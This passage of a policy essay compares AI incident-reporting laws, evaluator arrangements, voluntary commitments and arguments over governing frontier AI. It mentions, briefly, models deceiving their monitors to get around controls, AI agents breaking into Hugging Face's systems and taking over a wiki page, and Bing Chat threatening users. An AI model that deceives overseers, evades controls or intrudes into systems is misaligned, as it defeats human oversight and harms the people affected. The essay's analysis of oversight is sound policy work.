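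| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Independent audits | Once a year, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Technical documents and reports of serious incidents | Documents on request; incidents "without undue delay" |

California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York is setting up an office to receive them in its Department of Financial Services, and the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for the EU's rules. Both states place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU instead applies its strictest rules to models that could pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any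 model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them.

A voluntary code of practice makes the EU's vague phrase "without undue delay" more precise. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report within 2 days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Staggering the deadlines is sensible, because officials can still learn from an incident after 15 days but need to hear of it much sooner if they are to help contain it.

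Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its model has been deceiving the staff who monitor it, in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The developer should report this to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The EU might not receive an incident report if nobody has been harmed and there has been no security breach.

A short deadline is also of little use if the company can reasonably decide that an event doesn't count. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

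- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to injury or death
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

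The takeover of a German wiki page by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the deception showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. Yet a regulator would want to study incidents like this before something worse happens, as aviation authorities study near misses.

Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice, so one that monitors its agents closely will send the state more reports than one that hardly looks. An official who compared companies by the number of reports could easily mistake the most careful company for the most dangerous.

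### Models that the laws may miss

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later reinforcement learning. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer operations than that. If his figures include all the training that SB 53 counts, those models fall below the law's threshold, including some that were among the best available. They could still exceed the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high.

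Anthropic publishes safety documents for its models anyway, so the practical effect may be small for now. But a legal threshold based on training compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed fell to a third each year, then two years after the law passed, a model trained just below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be about as capable as one trained with nine times that much compute when it passed. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly or use test results as well.

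Models that companies use only internally are a bigger omission, since they can be more capable than anything on sale. California's law does the most to address this. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are useful, but they contain the company's own judgement of the risk. They needn't list the models in use or what each one is for, and officials can't tell from them what the company failed to consider. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so the public has to wait for whatever the company chooses to publish.

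The EU can learn about some models before their training ends, because a company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations or knowing that it will. But the rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The law's introductory text excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's public products.

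Illinois's annual audits let an independent auditor compare a company's promises with its records, so a regulator does not have to take the company's word for what it has done. But at the pace METR estimated in November 2026, models' time horizons grow about tenfold in the year between audits, so a finding about last year's models may be of little use in judging current ones. An audit of the company's procedures would stay relevant for longer than an audit of any particular model.

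Penalties vary greatly too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California up to $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A developer of that size might treat the American fines as a minor expense and comply mainly to protect its reputation.

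Britain relies on testing by government scientists. According to a government factsheet, AISI tests leading models before and after release and uses the results to help companies strengthen their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff can therefore check a developer's account against their own results, which officials who only receive reports can't do. But AISI isn't a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation for early access and can't order them to hold back a model.

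### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can see things that no current law requires companies to report. Their work grew out of smaller reviews. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents so that it could review one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

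Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed continuing access of this kind for the whole industry in the autumn of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic committed itself without waiting for its competitors and has since begun. He also wants American legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators. The arrangements that Anthropic announced in October and OpenAI in November differ in several ways:

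| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

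Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access than METR's six staff and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has chosen several organisations with different specialities, so one may notice a problem that another isn't looking for. Goodfire, for example, specialises in interpretability. But evaluators with a narrow scope may miss the most serious problem if it lies just outside that scope. Evaluators with employee-like access can follow a suspicion from one team to another, though six people may not have time to do so in a large company.

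Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks and can look at their books all year round. The daily access is similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. An AI company that invites evaluators in can, in principle, decline to renew the arrangement, so an evaluator who expects to need the company's cooperation next year may hesitate to publish a damaging report. Legislation of the kind Amodei wants could remove this problem by making access compulsory.

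Some redactions are necessary, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Evaluators could state, for each one, whether they agree that it was necessary and whether it changes their conclusion. A month's delay makes little difference to a report about last year's incident, but it may make a report on a model that goes on sale next week too late to influence anyone's decision.

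Evaluators also have to be competent, well funded and secure. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating incidents. It also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But an organisation that knows the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target, and a serious leak from one evaluator could make companies reluctant to give any evaluator access.

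METR is present at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can apply similar standards to the two competitors. Readers can't assume that two separate company reports use similar standards. But if METR overlooks a certain kind of danger, it may overlook it at both companies.

### The commitments made at the White House

The United States has no federal law that gives regulators comparable information. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump met the heads of leading technology companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

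Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the document has four points. Companies promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models are aligned. They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on how well the controls work.

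These commitments could better inform a company's directors, who have the authority to demand answers and to replace a chief executive who doesn't give them. But the commitments don't create a public authority with a right to see the same reports, and the White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into models because they are so complex. That complexity is why officials need expert help and good access. Anthropic has found a way to give access to METR's staff, who are also outsiders.

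Companies have made voluntary promises of this sort before. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they promised to develop generative AI in a safe, secure and transparent way, and intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the new agreement was "a start". Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse.

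*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Cato generally prefers self-regulation to government rules, so its reservation is more informative than its approval. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach, saying that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the competition between companies would reduce the risks (quoted in Duball).

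A reasonable argument for self-regulation is that companies know their models better than legislators do and can change a procedure in a week. This supports letting them design many of their own controls, but not letting them decide alone whether the controls have worked, since each company gains from a favourable answer. The agreement's outside evaluations could provide an independent answer, but only if the evaluators have good access and people outside the company can read the results.

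### What the public knows and expects

The public sees the products that AI companies sell but little of what comes next, and survey results fit this pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults. *The AI expectations gap*, which the company published in October, reports that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

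The staff who responded may have been more optimistic than those who didn't, but this probably can't explain the whole gap. If at least 43% of staff responded, staff overall would still be more optimistic than the public even if every employee who ignored the survey disagreed with the statement (0.43 × 91% ≈ 39%). A more important bias is that people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and its employees profit if the company succeeds. On the other hand, employees see unreleased models, which gives them evidence the public lacks.

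Nobody can check whether the public or company staff are right until 2030, so the gap between their answers doesn't show that the public is wrong. Todd documented the public's record of underestimating AI progress, which gives some reason to think that staff are closer to the truth. Anthropic's survey also came before October's 722 mathematics manuscripts and November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, either of which could have raised the public's expectations. Independent experts also often expect slower change than company staff do, so some disagreement would remain even if everyone were well informed.

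The two groups already agree about today's products, so explaining those products better would do little to close this gap. Information about unreleased models and companies' plans would help more.

Surveys suggest that many people in other countries know much less about AI than Americans do. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. About half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. AI use has grown greatly since that survey, so awareness is probably higher now. Even so, if a summary of a frontier model were written for readers in California, it would require knowledge that most people in the world may not have.

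Awareness also depends on how visible a use of AI is. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew that governments could use AI to help assess eligibility for welfare benefits. People can't challenge an automated decision, such as the loss of a benefit, if they don't know that AI was involved.

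People who have heard a lot about AI may still not understand it, because much of what they heard may be wrong. None of these results comes from testing people's factual knowledge of a new model.

When something goes wrong, the public often learns about it through journalists and courts. In September, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Duball notes a class-action lawsuit over the break-in, which could bring out more documents if it goes ahead. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public share offering that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Companies have to tell investors about serious risks before selling them shares, but people who will live with the results without buying shares have no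 equally broad right to be told.

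## The case for making these global goals, and the objections

Someone in Kenya can lose a job or fall victim to a cyberattack because of a model built in California, but has no vote there and no right to see the developer's incident reports. This is one reason to treat predictable and comprehensible AI development as international goals. No single author has set out the whole case, but the arguments that various people make for it add up to four premises:

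1. A society can steer a technology only if it can see what is coming and understand its choices.
2. Frontier AI does not currently allow this well enough.
3. Competition stops any one company or country from correcting the problem alone.
4. International measures could help at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, governments have good reason to pursue the two goals together. People have challenged every one of them.

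### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known support for the first premise comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and that both conditions rarely hold at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote. Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) applies the quoted line to AI.

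His example was the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the harm, but roads, suburbs and millions of jobs depend on cars. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the dilemma as a formal argument:

- People try to control a technology either early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
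- Early attempts fail because the predictions are unreliable.
- Late attempts fail because the technology has become too rigid.
- Therefore, attempts to control technology fail.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early predictions are poor partly because new technologies keep changing and their effects show up only as people use them on a large scale. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that the dilemma may be more apparent in AI than anywhere else. For instance, once a hospital has organised its bookings, billing and triage around a model, withdrawing it is much harder than rejecting it at the start. Better forecasts would help the hospital decide whether to adopt the model before depending on it, and a better understanding of the model would help staff notice harm sooner, while the hospital can still switch.

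Collingridge expected people to keep making mistakes, so he wanted them to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasting. He called this quality corrigibility. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes his advice to keep several options open and to prefer many small units to a few large ones, even if that is less efficient. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power and the space shuttle. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres and specialised chips, also has most of these warning signs.

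If Collingridge is right, a society might steer AI by correcting its mistakes instead of foreseeing them. But Croy points out that nobody can decide how much to spend on corrigibility without some forecast. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $1 billion a year and would halve the damage from AI accidents. The system is worth the money only if accidents would otherwise cause more than $2 billion in damage a year, so deciding whether to build it requires an estimate of that damage.

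Croy also observes that ignorance comes in degrees. People in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. He concludes that developers should always pursue some corrigible options, but that not every technology has to be corrigible. This supports a more modest version of the first premise, that a society needs enough foresight to know which mistakes it must be able to reverse.

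### Resilience instead of foresight

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers, for example by banning a drug. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them, as a drug industry does when it develops treatments for new diseases. Wildavsky thought anticipation works better only if people know what will happen, when, how and on what scale, and act on that knowledge. Because people seldom know this much, he argued in *Searching for Safety* that resilience is usually the better strategy.

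Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) made an exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accepting that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. Whether this exception applies to AI depends largely on whether people could recover from its worst failures.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience to AI risks in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They think that keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is a brittle strategy, because a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. They prefer to spread defences across society. After worms caused billions of dollars of damage on the early internet, people improved browsers and operating systems and paid researchers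 to report security flaws, rather than restricting access to computers. Governments could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience also has limits, since a hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. If it spreads quickly, people will have less time to learn from small failures before they face large ones.

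Governments could also write rules that would work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, as Xavier (2026) recommends in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. These rules would include "if-then" triggers. For example, if models reached a certain level of skill at hacking, stricter controls on access would take effect automatically. Officials wouldn't need to predict when models would reach that level, but someone would have to measure their skill to know when they had.

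Resilience also requires information. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to build early warning systems and quickly share what they learn. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats reducing uncertainty as a major goal of AI policy. They oppose restrictions based on speculative forecasts, but they support much of the openness that would make AI development comprehensible.

### Popper on predicting knowledge

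There is good evidence that people neither foresee nor understand frontier AI well enough: most forecasters have underestimated its progress, and its developers can't fully explain their own models. Karl Popper's argument suggests that part of this problem has no solution. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the version he published in 1957, which has three main steps:

- The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
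- Nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow.
- Therefore, nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper defended the middle step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have described in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have made the discoveries behind it. The argument seems to apply especially strongly to AI development, which consists largely of discoveries.

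But Popper still thought that social scientists could make and test conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated these from prophecies, which have the form "Y will happen". Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system, unlike a society, is isolated and repeats itself.

A regulator who knows a company's plans can forecast the compute for a training run months in advance, even without knowing what the model will be able to do. If the company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds California's legal threshold of 10²⁶.

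People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it is. A forecaster who can't solve a certain mathematical problem can still give a 70% chance that AI will solve it by June, and others can check the forecast afterwards. Popper's argument is about the content of future knowledge, so it doesn't rule out forecasts of when someone will reach a specified result.

But such forecasts often extend a trend, and Popper warned against confusing trends with laws. A trend can change when the conditions behind it change, as the trend in AI progress did when reasoning models arrived.

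Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for unintended harm and corrects it. In the open society he wanted, citizens could criticise policies and governments would drop the ones that failed. People can do this without long-range forecasts, but they need to see and understand what is happening. His argument is therefore a reason to expect less from the goal of predictable development and to put more effort into making development comprehensible.

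Society may also see enough of AI development already. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that new AI abilities take a long time to affect the economy, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. When they wrote in May 2026, US unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was about average. The delay is a reason to think governments will have some warning of mass job losses. But as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can misuse a model without waiting for companies to adopt it. AI companies can also use new models in their own research long before customers see them. The case for earlier warning is strongest for these uses.

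### The pressure not to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might let AI's capabilities advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories said that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

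The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They compete with one another, so they are well placed to know how strong the pressure is. Some signatories also said they found it hard to keep up. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace had been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI's capabilities.

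A simple game shows how the pressure works. Suppose two companies can each pause for a few months to study their newest models, or keep racing. The first number in each cell is what company A gains, and the second is what company B gains:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gains 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gains 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and gain 1, although each would gain 3 if both paused. To get that better outcome, they need an agreement that someone can enforce.

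But suppose a company that races alone gains only 2, perhaps because a serious accident would hurt the whole industry. Each company will then pause if it is confident that the other will too, so it may be enough for each to know what the other intends. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the statement. He thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. It is unclear which game better describes the real companies, and the answer could change as the risks grow.

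Competition explains companies' failure to slow down better than it explains their secrecy. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and California and the EU passed disclosure laws without a treaty. A company that publishes a safety report may lose very little to its rivals. Countries can therefore make AI development somewhat more comprehensible on their own, but they can't inspect a foreign company's internal models or be sure that a rival government will warn them about a dangerous one.

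The AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, objects to the way the industry talks about competition with China. If AI is seen as an arms race, any restraint on a company looks like a threat to national security, and the company can use this argument to avoid even duties it could easily meet. A good response is to ask which disclosure would help which rival, and how. Sometimes the company will have a convincing answer, for example when a regulator wants it to publish its training methods.

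### Who should set the terms

Many of the people calling for coordination run the companies it would restrain. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, common rules for AI companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom, but argued that AI companies shouldn't design the remedy. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thought that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

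In his most specific criticism, Karpf predicts that AI companies will capture their evaluators unless the evaluators are backed by government oversight and the threat of large fines, as bank examiners are. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much as the company employee at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company, and may not want to annoy it before then. If the company's investors pay the evaluator a salary close to the employee's, the evaluator depends on those investors. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

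Critics on both the right and the left have questioned Amodei's motives. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* presented his warnings as a convenient way to crush competitors. On the left, The New Republic mocked him for offering a plan to save everyone from the products that were making him rich.

These criticisms are good reasons not to let companies write the rules, but they don't show that the rules are unnecessary. Karpf himself wants stronger government enforcement. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't ask for self-regulation either, since it addresses its request to the US government. A regulator could deal with part of the salary problem by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them well from a levy on all frontier developers. Evaluators might still hope for a job at one of the companies, so the regulator could also make them wait a year or two before taking one.

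### What cooperation might cost

Governments have three main reasons to worry about the cost of international measures. They could lose an advantage over rivals, spread dangerous knowledge or give officials too much power. The first two costs depend mostly on what people share:

| Information | How it helps officials | How a rival or attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and size of a planned training run | Gives them time to prepare tests | Little use, and rivals may have guessed it |
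| How often a model breaks its rules | Shows whether safeguards work | Shows which models are easiest to misuse |
| Prompts that defeat a safeguard | Lets them check a repair | Gives an attacker a working method |
| Details of a new training method | Helps experts look for causes of failure | Helps a rival copy the model |

Kapoor and Narayanan think that hostile states can match frontier capabilities within months. If a company has a six-month lead, most of its secrets will soon lose their value, so it can disclose older results with little loss. But if a country's companies stopped work for six months while others continued, the country could lose its whole lead. Companies would therefore give up much less of their advantage if they only had to give notice of a training run than if they had to delay it.

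Sharing information can also make people less safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that governments don't necessarily govern AI better by exchanging more information and commitments, and recommended looking for forms of collaboration that bring benefits without unnecessary danger. A common solution is for companies to give officials the full documents and publish a redacted version. This is harder internationally, because more officials are involved and they may work for rival governments. If each government has an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten governments and 64% with fifty. Governments should therefore share their conclusions much more widely than the details behind them.

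Forecasts carry a similar risk. If a leading company announces that it expects to automate a difficult kind of research next year, governments can prepare, but competitors also learn that the company has found a promising approach.

Another objection concerns liberty. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a serious attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would require licences and restrictions on open-weight models, and they ask whether its supporters would also restrict the movement of researchers. They recall that the US government once tried to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan worry mainly about controls on what people may build and publish, and much less about requirements for transparency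 and auditing, which they say both sides of the debate support.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make the most optimistic estimate of the costs. They want governments to build expertise, collect information and prepare flexible powers now, then decide later whether to restrict AI. They say this would impose only "negligible burdens" on companies, and that taxpayers would pay most of the bill. That is plausible for whistleblower protections and for exchanges of information between governments. But their recommendations also include mandatory testing before release, and a month-long test could matter a lot to a company with a three-month lead.

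The US government may not accept even modest burdens. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Donald Trump ordered the removal of barriers to AI development in January 2025. In December 2025, he issued an executive order to try to stop the states from regulating AI, which Congress had declined to do. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The United States has most of the leading developers, so an agreement without it would leave out much of frontier AI development.

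Earlier in November, however, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. An exchange of notices that included China would meet that condition more easily than a licensing system. Other countries could also start without the United States. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the global governance of AI as an emerging, fragmented field in which several bodies have overlapping responsibilities, and one of them can act before anyone completes an overall design. The fourth premise is therefore convincing for modest measures such as notices and shared test results, but for more demanding ones it depends on political support that doesn't yet exist.

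### Demanding evidence before regulating

People who want better information about AI still disagree about how much proof of danger a government needs before it regulates. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, 17 researchers argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that no past data exists to calibrate estimates of the risk from extremely capable AI.

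The worry is reasonable, because Collingridge's dilemma can apply to laws too. Legislators know least about a new technology when they write the first rules for it, and by the time they discover a mistake, companies and agencies may have organised themselves around those rules. But if legislators wait, people may suffer harm that an earlier law would have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this trade-off the "evidence dilemma".

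Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get, because the companies hold much of it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Casper and colleagues also compare current demands for proof with those of the tobacco industry and its allies, who used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. The comparison shows that such demands can be insincere, but it can't prove any particular one wrong.

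Existing evidence can also be reassuring for bad reasons. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are too few to rule out even a 28% chance of disaster on each flight (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Engineers' warnings deserved more weight than they received.

Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise that distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it also justifies introducing rules that produce more evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they found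 that Britain and the United States each had only one of the 15, a government AI institute.

A calculation shows why evidence can be worth paying for even when nobody has proved that there is a danger. Suppose officials think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it will bring benefits of $8 billion, and if it is dangerous, releasing it will do $50 billion of damage. The expected value of releasing it untested is:

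0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 50 = $2.2 billion

If a perfect test lets officials release the model only when it is safe, the expected value rises by $5 billion to 0.9 × 8 = $7.2 billion, so the test is worth up to $5 billion. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so they are worth less. A test is worth nothing if officials will release the model whatever the result, perhaps because no law allows them to block it.

Critics fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this will happen only if the information these rules produce persuades policymakers, which is how democracy should work. That is mostly right, although a single frightening incident could also persuade policymakers to pass a bad law. Process rules also aren't always easy to distinguish from stricter ones. A rule that developers must complete a risk assessment before they continue training is about process,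 but if the assessment takes six months, the rule works like a temporary ban.

### Safety and democratic consent

If predictability and comprehensibility matter only because they make people safer, they have no value when they don't reduce harm. Two thought experiments can help test this.

Suppose every government learns that AI systems will permanently disable the world's power grids in two years. Scientists explain the cause so clearly that every adult understands it. Each of the companies responsible is afraid of losing to the others, so none will stop, and no institution has the power to make them.

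The knowledge still has some value. People can store food, move closer to their families and decide how to spend the time they have, just as many patients with an incurable disease want to know their diagnosis. But this would not be a success for AI policy, and a treaty that improved forecasts without giving anyone the authority to act on them could leave the world in this position.

Suppose an AI system decides how a country spends its public money. Health improves and poverty falls every year, and people know for certain that the system will never cause harm, but nobody can explain its decisions or predict what it will do next year. Many people would still object that they can't judge the system's choices, argue for better ones or give informed consent to its power. Yet nothing is missing here if predictability and comprehensibility are only a means to safety.

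Part of this discomfort may come from doubting the guarantee, since in real life people couldn't know that such a system was harmless without understanding it or watching it for a long time. Citizens also accept vaccines and central banks without understanding them, but experts understand those fairly well, and legislators can change the rules that govern them. If citizens voted for the AI system after an honest warning that nobody could explain it, and could vote to switch it off, much of the objection would disappear. This suggests that consent depends less on understanding how a system works than on understanding the choice and being able to reverse it.

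People can also give or refuse consent to a company's aims before anyone knows the results. Genus and Stirling argue that accountability should cover the motives and priorities behind a new technology, even when nobody can foresee its particular effects. To ask why a company is automating AI research instead of concentrating on medicine, citizens need to know that it has made this choice, but they don't need a forecast of the effects.

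These reasons lead to different policies. If safety is all that matters, companies could tell a few well-qualified inspectors everything and tell the public almost nothing. If consent matters too, citizens need an account they can understand and a way to object. Governments will probably find it easier to cooperate on safety. China is unlikely to sign an agreement whose purpose is democratic consent, but it has as much reason as the United States to avoid a catastrophe. But an agreement based on safety alone would let governments inform each other without telling their own citizens anything.

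## International measures for notice, disclosure and shared assessment

Governments that distrust each other can still agree to exchange information. During the Cold War and for decades afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, told each other about their nuclear weapons. Diplomats call such exchanges confidence-building measures. They include notices, data and visits meant to reduce surprise and suspicion between states. Similar measures for AI would let governments learn about each other's frontier models without requiring anyone to slow AI development.

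### Advance notice of military exercises

A large military exercise can look like the start of an invasion. The 57 countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States, try to prevent this confusion through an agreement called the Vienna Document. A country must notify the others at least 42 days before an exercise involving 9,000 troops or more. The notice covers the purpose, dates and location, and the numbers of troops and major weapons. If 13,000 or more troops are involved, the country must also let the others send observers, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012).

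Fixed thresholds give countries an incentive to stay just below them. In 2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, but some Western officials estimated that the true number was several times higher. The Vienna Document also has an exception for snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their troops. Countries have to announce these only when they begin.

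On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used another part of the agreement to ask Russia to explain the forces massing near their border. Russia didn't answer within the required 48 hours, and it invaded on 24 February. The agreement gave Ukraine no way to stop the build-up, but Russia's silence was a further warning because it had promised to answer such questions.

### Data exchanges and inspections under New START

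New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. The *New START Treaty* limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To check those limits, the two countries needed to know much more about each other's forces than a notice of an exercise would tell them:

| Measure | What each country learned |
|---|---|
| Database | Numbers, types and locations of the other's weapons, updated every six months |
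| Notifications | Changes between updates, such as the movement of a launcher |
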